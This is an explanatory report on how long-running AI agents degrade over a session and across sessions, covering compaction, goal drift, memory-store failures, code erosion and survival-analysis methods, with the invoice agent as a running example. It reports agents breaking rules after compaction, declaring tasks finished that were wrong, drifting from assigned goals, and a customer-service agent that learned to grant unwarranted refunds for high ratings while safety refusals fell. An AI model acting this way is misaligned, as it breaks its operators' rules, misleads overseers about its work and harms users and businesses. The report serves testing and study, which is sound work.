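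The evidence on the newest models is less specific. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can build working 3D scenes in code. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as they did on short sequences, though GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's own harness. However, a scene with more stages is harder to build, so the result does not show whether earlier errors caused the decline.

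An early sign of self-conditioning is that the agent repeats an action that has already failed or an answer that someone has already rejected. To test whether the history is the cause, the tester can copy the run at that point, correct the past errors in the copy while keeping the history the same length, and see whether the agent does better on the next steps.

### Errors that remain in files and databases

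That comparison works for a running total, which exists only in the text. Most agents also change files and databases, and correcting the text does not undo those changes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an incorrect table or a mistaken diagnosis from an early step as if it were sound, and produce results that are consistent with each other but wrong.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that deleting an agent's mistakes from its history, as a harness designer might do to reduce self-conditioning, can backfire. They had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 half-finished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. The wrong value stayed in the grid, but the researchers varied the history that the new model saw. They then scored the next three entries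 that needed work, which usually included the wrong one.

With the original history, the models got 50% of these entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the figure fell to 44%. When the researchers instead left the mistake visible and added a note that pointed it out and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after an equally long note with no useful information. Both the rewritten history and the note showed the correct value. The rewritten history may have made the entry look finished, so the models moved on, but the experiment does not settle this.

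In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. An agent changed a database, and the researchers either kept or undid the change. They then showed the next model a message saying the change had succeeded or failed.

| Database | Tasks completed after a "success" message | Tasks completed after a "failure" message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change undone | 28% | 45% |
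| Change kept | 49% | 38% |

In each row, the true message led to better results. These models are recent. Agents also produce such errors on their own. The researchers took the planning tasks from earlier runs, in which agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid held a wrong value that the software had confirmed as entered.

A tester can detect this early by comparing the agent's account of its work with the actual state of its files every few steps. For the invoice agent, the tester would check the payments it reports having made against the bank's list. A tester who plants faults also needs to test a false line in the transcript separately from a false entry in the supplier database, because an agent may cope with one but not the other.

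### What a summary leaves out

Compaction removes text on purpose, and a failure often starts when the summariser drops something important. The summary can also fail altogether. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened by accident while agents were being trained to work at a command line. In one training campaign, the requested summaries were too long for the space set aside for the context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then fell back on a short fragment of the history. Training continued throughout, but agents repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more agents ran out of time.

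This was an incident, not a controlled experiment, and the model's weights were changing at the same time. A tester also can't rely on the number of turns alone, because in the team's main training run, turns per task roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21, while the agents were improving. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent remembers after each compaction and whether it repeats work whose results it has lost. The log of failed summaries would have been an even earlier sign.

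A summary that succeeds can still lose a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. After a long stretch of unrelated work, the harness compacted the history, and then a user asked for something the rule prohibited. None of the seven models broke a rule when the full history was in view. The table shows how often they broke a rule after one compaction, and how often they took the same action when nobody had given them the rule. Each figure for a single model comes from 27 trials.

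| Model | Rule lost or kept by one compaction | Never given the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 30% | 47% |

Chen then tested whether the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it could see a long, uncompacted history. When given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The failures were therefore due to the loss of the rule rather than the length of the history.

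Whether the rule survives depends mainly on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Its good result in the table therefore comes more from its summaries than from its judgement. With LangMem, a software library for agent memory, it broke the rules in 70% of trials. A company that switches to a cheaper model for its summaries has in effect changed its agent, so the old test results no longer apply.

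Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. The final figure is well above the 47% for models that never had the rule, so this test probably used a more susceptible mix of models and tasks than the table does. The two sets of figures should therefore not be combined into one curve. Shorter summaries also kept the rule less often. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share that kept it fell from 88% to 23%. The main experiment also used tight limits, so agents with more generous ones should lose fewer rules.

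Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as reading out a secret key. A safety test made up of obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

The invoice agent's £5,000 rule is safe if the harness keeps standing instructions out of compaction, but that doesn't protect an instruction the manager sends at 11 a.m., such as "hold everything from Hartley until I've spoken to them". Chen found that copying the rule back in word for word after each compaction reduced violations to zero in all seven models.

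A rule missing from a compaction summary is the easiest early sign to check in a long run. A tester can read each summary as soon as the harness writes it. In a sample of 81 compacted histories, agents broke none of the rules that the summary had kept and 40% of the rules it had dropped. The detection window runs from the compaction to the next request that the missing rule would have stopped.

### Goals that shift

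An agent can stop following its instructions even while they are still in its context. In 2025 Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with a single goal, such as maximising profit. The agents also received news and messages from stakeholders that pushed them towards a different goal, such as cutting emissions. Several agents gradually moved the fund's money towards the competing goal. The researchers attributed this mainly to pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the behaviour it sees in its context.

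Under the same pressure, newer models hardly drift at all. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test and measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T is the total. The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if it all serves the competing one. Over 30 steps, the old model GPT-4o-mini drifted. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all stayed at or very near 0.

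The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over for the next 10. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without reasoning, generally moved further from the goal. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini again worked first, and the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Only GPT-5.1 always got back to 0 within 10 steps.

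Some of the damage in that harder version was in the portfolio rather than the text. Several models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Unclear instructions also contributed in some tests, and GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. Some apparent changes of goal may therefore be reasonable doubt about what the goal requires.

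An agent can take over from a weaker model in practice when a harness switches to a cheaper model for routine steps and then back again. An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

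These experiments used 10 runs per model, and results varied widely between runs. In a smaller experiment on prioritising hospital patients, the effect of inherited context depended heavily on the setting. All the models tested are at least about a year old, so it is unclear whether current models inherit drift. Passing the 30-step test alone would be weak evidence that they don't, because Qwen3-235B passed it perfectly and then failed after the takeover.

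A tester looking for early drift should measure what the agent does. Asking it to state its goal would have missed most of these cases, since several models described the goal correctly but left their money in the wrong place. The invoice agent's manager might press it all day to clear the backlog, so a useful measure is the share of doubtful bills it refers to a person each hour, given a comparable mix of bills.

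### Outdated facts beside current ones

The last mechanism starts with a fact that changes during the run. Suppose the context contains Hartley's old bank account in twelve places and its new one in a single message. The agent pays the old account, even though nothing is missing from the context and nobody made a mistake earlier. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift, which it defines as the agent acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact, constraint or dependency that was set or changed earlier and is present in the context.

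One experiment used questions about long conversations that had taken place over many sessions. Each prompt contained every fact needed for the answer, so that errors could not come from failing to find the information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these errors were state drift, about 5% of all the questions. Drift was most common where an answer had to combine facts from several sessions.

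The drift label is hard to apply. Kappa measures agreement between judges, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.67 between two rounds of judging, but only 0.37 with a judge from another model family. People who labelled the same kind of failures found less drift than the models did, so Fan and colleagues treat the models' rates as upper limits. On other benchmarks, the judges attributed between 19% (travel planning) and 63.5% (shopping) of failures to drift.

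Turning on reasoning did not clearly help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 76% on 50 questions with reasoning and 84% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping an explicit list of current facts did help. The list marked replaced facts as out of date and flagged anything that depended on them. On the researchers' own benchmark, adding such a list to six existing memory and retrieval systems raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points. A comparison with extra text of the same length and cost suggested that 15 to 32 of those points came from the list's structure.

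State drift can get worse as a run continues because more changes leave more outdated facts in the context, though it need not. Serval's ledger experiment offers indirect evidence of this effect. The model also had to say whether it had seen each record's code before. It mistook a new code for an old one once in 3,860 chances in the first 200 steps, and 39 times in 3,740 chances in the next 200. The context was longer and held more codes in the later steps, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It used one small model without reasoning, so the size of the increase may not apply to current agents.

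It is better to define drift beforehand because it is so hard to label afterwards. Fan and colleagues wrote down the answer an out-of-date agent would give to each question in their benchmark, and scored it separately from other wrong answers. A tester can do the same during a long run. After Hartley's account changes, the tester asks the invoice agent where it would send the next payment. If the agent gives the old account, the tester has found the fault before any money has moved.

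## How faults carry over from one session to the next

The repeated mistakes and outdated messages in a context window disappear when the session ends, but the agent's notes and files remain. Some agents also write down lessons for later sessions. The invoice agent starts its 51st session with an empty context, then reads notes from the previous 50, opens a payment spreadsheet it has edited all week and perhaps follows advice it wrote on Tuesday. Any of these can carry a fault forward, though they can also make the agent better at its job. Here, a cycle is one session or, for a coding agent, one stage of a growing project.

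### Four ways a memory store can fail

AgingBench tests how well agents remember facts over many sessions. Zhu and colleagues built it around four mechanisms, each with its own measure of loss.

| Mechanism | What happens | Invoice agent | How AgingBench measures the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | The system drops details when it writes or rewrites its memory | The Hartley note no longer mentions which job the manager approved | Share of facts missing from memory at the end |
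| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one, even though it is intact and up to date | A search for Hartley returns notes on Hartwell and Hartfield | Fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory |
| Revision | The agent uses an old version of something that has changed | It pays Hartley's old bank account | Share of changed values for which the agent gives an old version |
| Maintenance | Someone changes the agent, and facts it had kept disappear | The company switches to a cheaper model for note-keeping | Extra facts lost, compared with an identical run without the change |

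Compression and interference get worse as the history grows, so the number of sessions is a sensible measure of exposure to them. Revision and maintenance losses follow particular events, so a tester should count updates and upgrades as well as sessions. For example, if the invoice agent's suppliers never changed their bank details, the agent could run for years without paying an old account.

### Test histories with known answers

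A program generates each AgingBench timeline by planting facts in ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant. The timelines cover six settings, including a researcher's papers, a person's budgets and diet, and a developer's code. In one timeline, the user wants to reserve a study room at the library and mentions a membership number, 46912. In later sessions, the user mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's. Each fact has 12 such similar facts that could be confused with it. Since the program planted everything, it can work out the right answer to any of its questions at any session.

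This allows answers to be scored by rule rather than by a model. An answer counts as correct if it matches the planted value or contains it with at most two extra words. Zhu and colleagues checked the scoring and found that the rules had wrongly rejected 0.26% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%. They also gave a strong model the complete history, and it answered 99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of them can be answered from the history.

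The timelines run for 50 to 200 sessions. In the main experiment, which used 50, the program introduced the basic facts in the first eight sessions. The agent then answered the same questions about them at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50. The researchers froze the memory while it answered so that the test would not change it. For the maintenance test, they replaced the model that writes the memory. They did this at session 30.

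### No memory system is best at everything

The table shows six of the ten memory systems. The small model GPT-6 Luna both maintained the memory and answered the questions, except in the maintenance test, where the older GPT-4o-mini maintained the memory. Loss ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (total).

| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
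| Naive RAG | Stores every exchange and searches them | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | Sorts exchanges into pages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short items and searches them | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | Edits a notebook after each session | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
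| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session in full and summarises the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Naive RAG, or plain retrieval, keeps everything, so it loses nothing to compression. Its accuracy on facts still falls by 37 percentage points because the search increasingly returns competing entries. It rarely returns "I don't know", so a reader would see confident answers throughout. Consolidating has the lowest revision loss in the table, but by session 50 it has lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

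No system has the lowest loss on all four mechanisms, and, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, the right choice depends on which failure matters most. But SimpleMem's losses in the table never exceed 0.11, and with Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the self-managed notebook loses more than 0.06 on any mechanism. So the better designs hardly degrade on simple facts over 50 sessions. The results vary a lot between timelines, most of all for maintenance, where the standard deviation for Summarize is 0.50, twice the loss itself.

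Whether a better model helps depends on what it does in the harness. When the whole history was in the context window, GPT-4o-mini got 8% of the facts right at session 50 and GPT-6 Luna got 94%. With Naive RAG, the same change of model raised accuracy only from 58% to 62%, because a model can't use a note that the search fails to return. An upgrade can even do harm, as when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from the older Haiku 4.5. The share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than if Haiku 4.5 had carried on, because Haiku 5.5 keeps fewer facts in this kind of memory. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test the new model on the old memory as well as on a fresh one.

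Questions about a value's history were much harder than questions about its current state once the value had changed many times. In timelines of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna had the full history in view. After six versions of a value, it gave the current one correctly 94% of the time and the number of versions 92% of the time. After 30 versions, those figures fell to 83% and 6%. Frequent changes to a supplier's bank details are a common sign of fraud, so if the invoice agent has to count them, the harness should keep the count in a proper record.

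### How one fact disappears

Zhu and colleagues followed one fact through two memories. In session 4, the user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. In a memory of the Summarize type, the line about the brand was 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite was too long, so the harness cut off the end and the fact was lost.

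In the self-managed notebook, GPT-4o-mini recorded the user's brand as a store. Once a note about a neighbour's favourite cosmetics appeared, the agent started giving the neighbour's brand as the user's. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

The line in the summary drifted towards the cut for more than 20 sessions, so a tester who tracked its position at each inspection could have predicted the loss. The notebook showed no such warning sign before the mass deletion, so the only protection there is to check the update itself. For example, the harness could hold any edit that deletes more than a tenth of the notes until a person has looked at it.

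### Finding the stage that failed

An agent with a memory store writes information down, retrieves it later and uses what it retrieved. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these steps failed, so AgingBench replaces them with perfect versions, starting with retrieval, to locate the failure.

The tester first runs the agent as it is and measures its accuracy, A₁. Next, the tester keeps the agent's own memory store but replaces the search with a perfect one, which returns every stored item that bears on the question. This gives A₂. Finally, the tester replaces the writing too, by handing the agent the original conversations in which the facts came up. This gives A₃. In both replacements, the agent also receives the rival or outdated values, with no hint as to which is right, so it still has to choose. The errors are then

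read error = A₂ − A₁

write error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose the invoice agent gets 62% of questions about its suppliers right. With a perfect search of its own notes it gets 74%, and with the original emails it gets 96%. The read error is then 12 percentage points, the write error is 22 and the use error is 4. A better search tool could recover at most 12 points, so the company would do better to change what the agent writes, for instance by making it copy approvals word for word.

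Some systems put their whole memory into the context window and have no search to replace. For these, the tester compares A₃ with A₁ directly, then looks at each wrong answer. It counts as a write error if the right value is missing from the memory text, and as a read error if the value is there but the agent overlooked it.

The same wrong answer can call for a better search in one memory system and better notes in another. In one example, a user has a budget app called PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. A friend, Alex, has a similar app called CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which bank the user's app works with, and six answered StarlingBank. Three of the six, including Naive RAG, answered correctly when given a perfect search. Naive RAG had already found both banks, but not the messages that connected StarlingBank to Alex. The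 other three needed the original conversations to answer correctly. One of them, Mem0, had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

The Hartley note is a write error like Mem0's, because the shortened entry left out which job the approval was for. A tester could confirm this by giving the agent the manager's original message instead of the note. If the agent then asks before paying, the fault occurred when the note was written.

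The method requires questions with known answers, which in a live system means keeping the original emails. It also understates the use error, because the perfect versions deliver clean extracts. Mem0's use error at session 50 was 2% with clean extracts, but rose to 20% when the researchers mixed the same extracts into the material the agent had actually retrieved. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a guide to which stage is most worth repairing, not as proof of the cause.

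### Questions are easier than tasks

Most of these results come from direct questions, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" In practice, a user is more likely to ask the agent to draft an email to the nutritionist, and the agent has to infer that it needs the name. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote the questions as such tasks, accuracy fell in all the memory systems and settings they tried. Systems that search their memory were affected from the earliest sessions, probably because an indirect request makes a poor search query. Most of the failed drafts looked complete but omitted the required detail, used a placeholder or gave a competing one. The agent asked the user for the detail in only a minority of failures.

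Scores from direct questions are therefore closer to an upper limit on how well the agent will perform at work. For example, asking the invoice agent for Hartley's account number is an easier test than giving it a Hartley bill to pay.

The benchmark's session counts should not be read as forecasts, because the histories are synthetic and the 50-session timelines contain as much competing material as the researchers otherwise spread over 200 sessions. An agent that deals with few similar suppliers may take much longer to lose as much, or may never do so.

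### Code that becomes harder to extend

An agent can inherit its own faults even without a memory store, because its next job starts from its earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent received a new specification and the code it had written so far, but none of the earlier conversation. The specifications described only what the program should do, so the agent chose the design. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent that builds its first version around Python has to rework it when the other languages are added.

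Besides testing whether the code worked, the researchers measured its quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions, the named blocks that make up a program. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a function, so every extra "if" adds one. A function's mass is its CC times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and four with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 200/280, or 71%. If the agent adds the next feature by patching the large function until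 it has a CC of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/440, or 82%.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The share of stages at which the code passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of each stage more than doubled. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5, the most successful, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages.

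The pass rate may fall partly because later stages are harder, since they add features to a larger program. Orlanski and colleagues always had the agent build on its own code, because replacing it with clean code would have removed the effect they wanted to observe. To measure how much the old code contributes to the decline, a tester would also need to run the late stages with a copy of the agent that starts from a well-built program with the same features.

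The researchers examined the histories of 473 Python projects on GitHub to see whether any growing program decays this way. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, half the 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose in 53% of them. It grew about five times faster per step in the agents' code, but this figure is rough because the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, whereas a step in the GitHub data is the interval between sampled edits to a program that is often mature.

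Asking for better code improved the initial code but did little to slow its decline. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% in three GPT models, but quality still tended to fall from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 9.2% of stages instead of 14.8%. Because quality tends to fall as the program changes, checking only the first version would overstate how good the agent's code will be after eight rounds of changes.

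### Lessons an agent writes for itself

Besides facts, such as details about suppliers, some agents record what worked and use it to decide what to do next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent saves runs that earned good feedback, later retrieves those that resemble a new task, and uses them to guide its decisions. If the feedback rewards the wrong behavior, the agent produces more of that behavior and saves the new runs to memory too.

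Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that an agent's safety can fall this way without an attacker. They had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies, then sent it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It isn't clear how much of this change came from what the strategies said, since any long technical text in the context might have had some effect. A tester could check by giving another copy of the agent unrelated notes of the same length.

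A second experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the logs record that the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The exact round has no wider significance, since this was one agent based on an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. The suddenness of the change is more important, because a gradual trend fitted to the first 50 rounds would not have predicted it. In the same study, models that retrained their own weights became steadily less safe instead.

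The invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the company rates it on how quickly it pays. One day it pays a £5,400 bill without asking, the supplier thanks it, and the agent writes a note that paying regular suppliers promptly gets good feedback. The note is true, so a reviewer checking for factual errors would approve it.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories by hand, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to leading models of 2025. On average, the models took an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and never did so without memory. Because the histories were written to mislead, this result shows that models are susceptible but not how often the problem arises. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the rate of harmful actions to 51.4%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's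 refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its starting rate.

Programs that an agent writes and saves can also carry faults into later tasks. In 25 further tests, an agent wrote a small program for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and was then given a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of the unsafe cases, the saved program was insecure. In the rest, the program was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so the fault did not carry over from the first task.

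An unwanted goal written into memory can persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work, as Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*.

### Where experience helps and where it stops

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as how agents improve from their own experience. Two studies tested this by running each agent twice on the same series of tasks, once with its history and once starting fresh on each task.

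Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used six series of tasks with something to learn in each. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names, and scores more highly the fewer searches it needs. The researchers expressed the benefit of experience as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

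If a fresh agent averages 0.40 out of 1 and the same agent with its history averages 0.55, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in context, gained 25.4%. The lowest average gain among the 12 systems tested was 6.2%.

Elaborate memory systems did not generally help more than keeping the plain history. Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% with a notepad it edited itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the plain history, 20.2% with Mem0 and about 8% with each of two other systems. This fits the AgingBench results, in which strong models barely declined when they could see the whole history. But keeping the whole history is possible only while it fits in the context window, and these series contained only tens of tasks.

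The benefit was also uneven. Sonnet 4.6 learned a lot about forecasting sales and almost nothing about playing poker or working in a particular codebase. Halfway through the database questions, the table names and formats changed, so some of what the agents had learned was no longer true. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when the feedback contradicted them. The agents also drew false general rules from a few cases.

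*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) tested five agents that build and improve statistical models. Each agent worked through series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. All five found good solutions sooner when they kept their history, mostly because their first working solution came faster or was better. After a quarter of the time, agents with a history led those without one by an average of 24.0 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Keeping a history substantially improved the final submissions of only one agent, Sonnet 4.6, which gained 7.6 points. The other four scored within a point of their results without a history, and Opus 5 did better with its history on only 34% of tasks.

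Part of the explanation is that fresh agents catch up when they have time. The logs also show some cases of an agent applying an old lesson too broadly. For example, detailed notes from earlier tasks led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so the small differences could be chance. The early lead is much less likely to be chance, because it is large and appears in every agent.

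These findings are consistent with the losses in AgingBench, which compares an agent with itself at session 8, while the two learning studies compare it with an agent that has no history. Suppose the invoice agent catches 90% of duplicate bills in week 4 and 80% in week 20, and a fresh copy catches 70%. By week 20 the agent has declined by 10 points but is still 10 points better than a fresh copy. Wiping its memory would make it worse, while restoring its notes from week 4 might make it better if the suppliers haven't changed much since.

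Both learning studies measured how well the agents did their tasks, but not whether they broke rules while doing them. The customer-service agent received a high rating for the refund that impaired its judgement.

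## Telling cumulative degradation from chance and from harder tasks

Suppose a company tests 1,000 copies of its invoice agent and plots the share that have never made an unapproved payment. The line starts at 100% and falls every week. Cumulative degradation, a constant risk of failure, or harder bills could each cause this decline. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to failure, offers ways to separate these explanations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied it to successive versions of one data set on AI agents. They concluded first that the hazard rate was constant, then that it fell, and most recently that it may rise.

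### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve, S(n), gives the share of agents that complete n cycles without failing. The hazard rate in cycle n is the share of the agents still going that fail in that cycle:

h(n) = (S(n − 1) − S(n)) / S(n − 1)

If 100 of the 1,000 copies fail in the first hundred sessions and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in the next hundred, the hazard is 10% per hundred sessions both times. The number of failures falls only because fewer copies are left to fail.

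NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* reserves the term "hazard rate" for first failures of things that nobody repairs. The invoice agent usually carries on after a bad payment, so a tester who counts every failure should report failures per session and not call that figure a hazard rate.

The Weibull curve is a common way to describe a hazard that changes with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k changes its form. The hazard is proportional to t to the power k − 1, so it falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. In an example from NIST, a car's fuel pump has a k of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours, and a typical driver uses it for 800 hours a year. About 30% of the pumps fail in the first five years. The same formula gives a 48% chance that a pump that survives those five years will fail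 in the next five.

The table shows three invented agents. Half the copies of each survive 350 sessions.

| Sessions completed | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| 350 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 700 | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| 1,400 | 25% | 6% | under 0.01% |

Survival falls in every column, so a falling curve is not evidence of build-up. The middle column approximates the agent with a fixed 1 in 500 chance of an unapproved payment. Replacing an old copy of that agent with a new one would not reduce the risk of failure, because both are equally likely to fail in their next session. Replacement would reduce the risk if k = 2 and increase it if k = 0.5.

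### A half-life for AI agents

METR's data set records how often various models complete tasks, mostly in software, that take people from seconds to many hours. Success rates fall as the tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard fits this decline about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Under this model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

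The model makes predictions about higher standards of reliability. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% reliability the length should be about a seventieth of the half-life. A constant hazard would make sense if a long task consists of many small ones and the agent has to get every one of them right.

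People did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The data also combined people of different abilities, which could explain the result too. According to a footnote, combining easy and hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

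### Fits that suggested a falling hazard

Early in 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and got a k below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Most models had a k of about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards overall but about the same k.

If k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Taken at face value, this means an agent that has run for a long time without failing is less likely to fail soon than one that has just started.

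Ord was more cautious about very reliable performance. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but at 99% reliability the Weibull curve predicts a task length only a twentieth as long. The choice of curve therefore matters most at the reliability levels companies usually need.

### How unlike tasks make the hazard seem to fall

The warning in Ord's footnote became the main objection to the new result. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a constant 1% chance of failure in each cycle, and the other half have a constant 10% chance. The hard tasks fail sooner, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going.

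| Cycle | Runs still going at its start | Share of these on hard tasks | Observed hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 77% | 38% | 4.4% |
| 11 | 63% | 28% | 3.5% |
| 21 | 47% | 13% | 2.2% |
| 41 | 34% | 2% | 1.2% |

The observed hazard falls by more than half in 20 cycles even though no task becomes safer. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to these runs would get a k below 1 and might conclude that the agent improves as it goes.

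Mixing can even hide degradation. Suppose every task's chance of failure grows by 2% of its value each cycle, so that it is almost 50% higher after 20 cycles. The observed hazard still falls, from 5.5% in cycle 1 to 2.7% in cycle 21. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, proved that this can happen with many standard failure curves, including some on which the hazard rises exponentially. In one of their examples, 70% of the units wear out with a k of 1.5 and the other 30% have a constant hazard. The failure rate of the whole group starts to fall while half of the units that wear out are still working. They note that engineers often pool data from different sources to get a larger sample.

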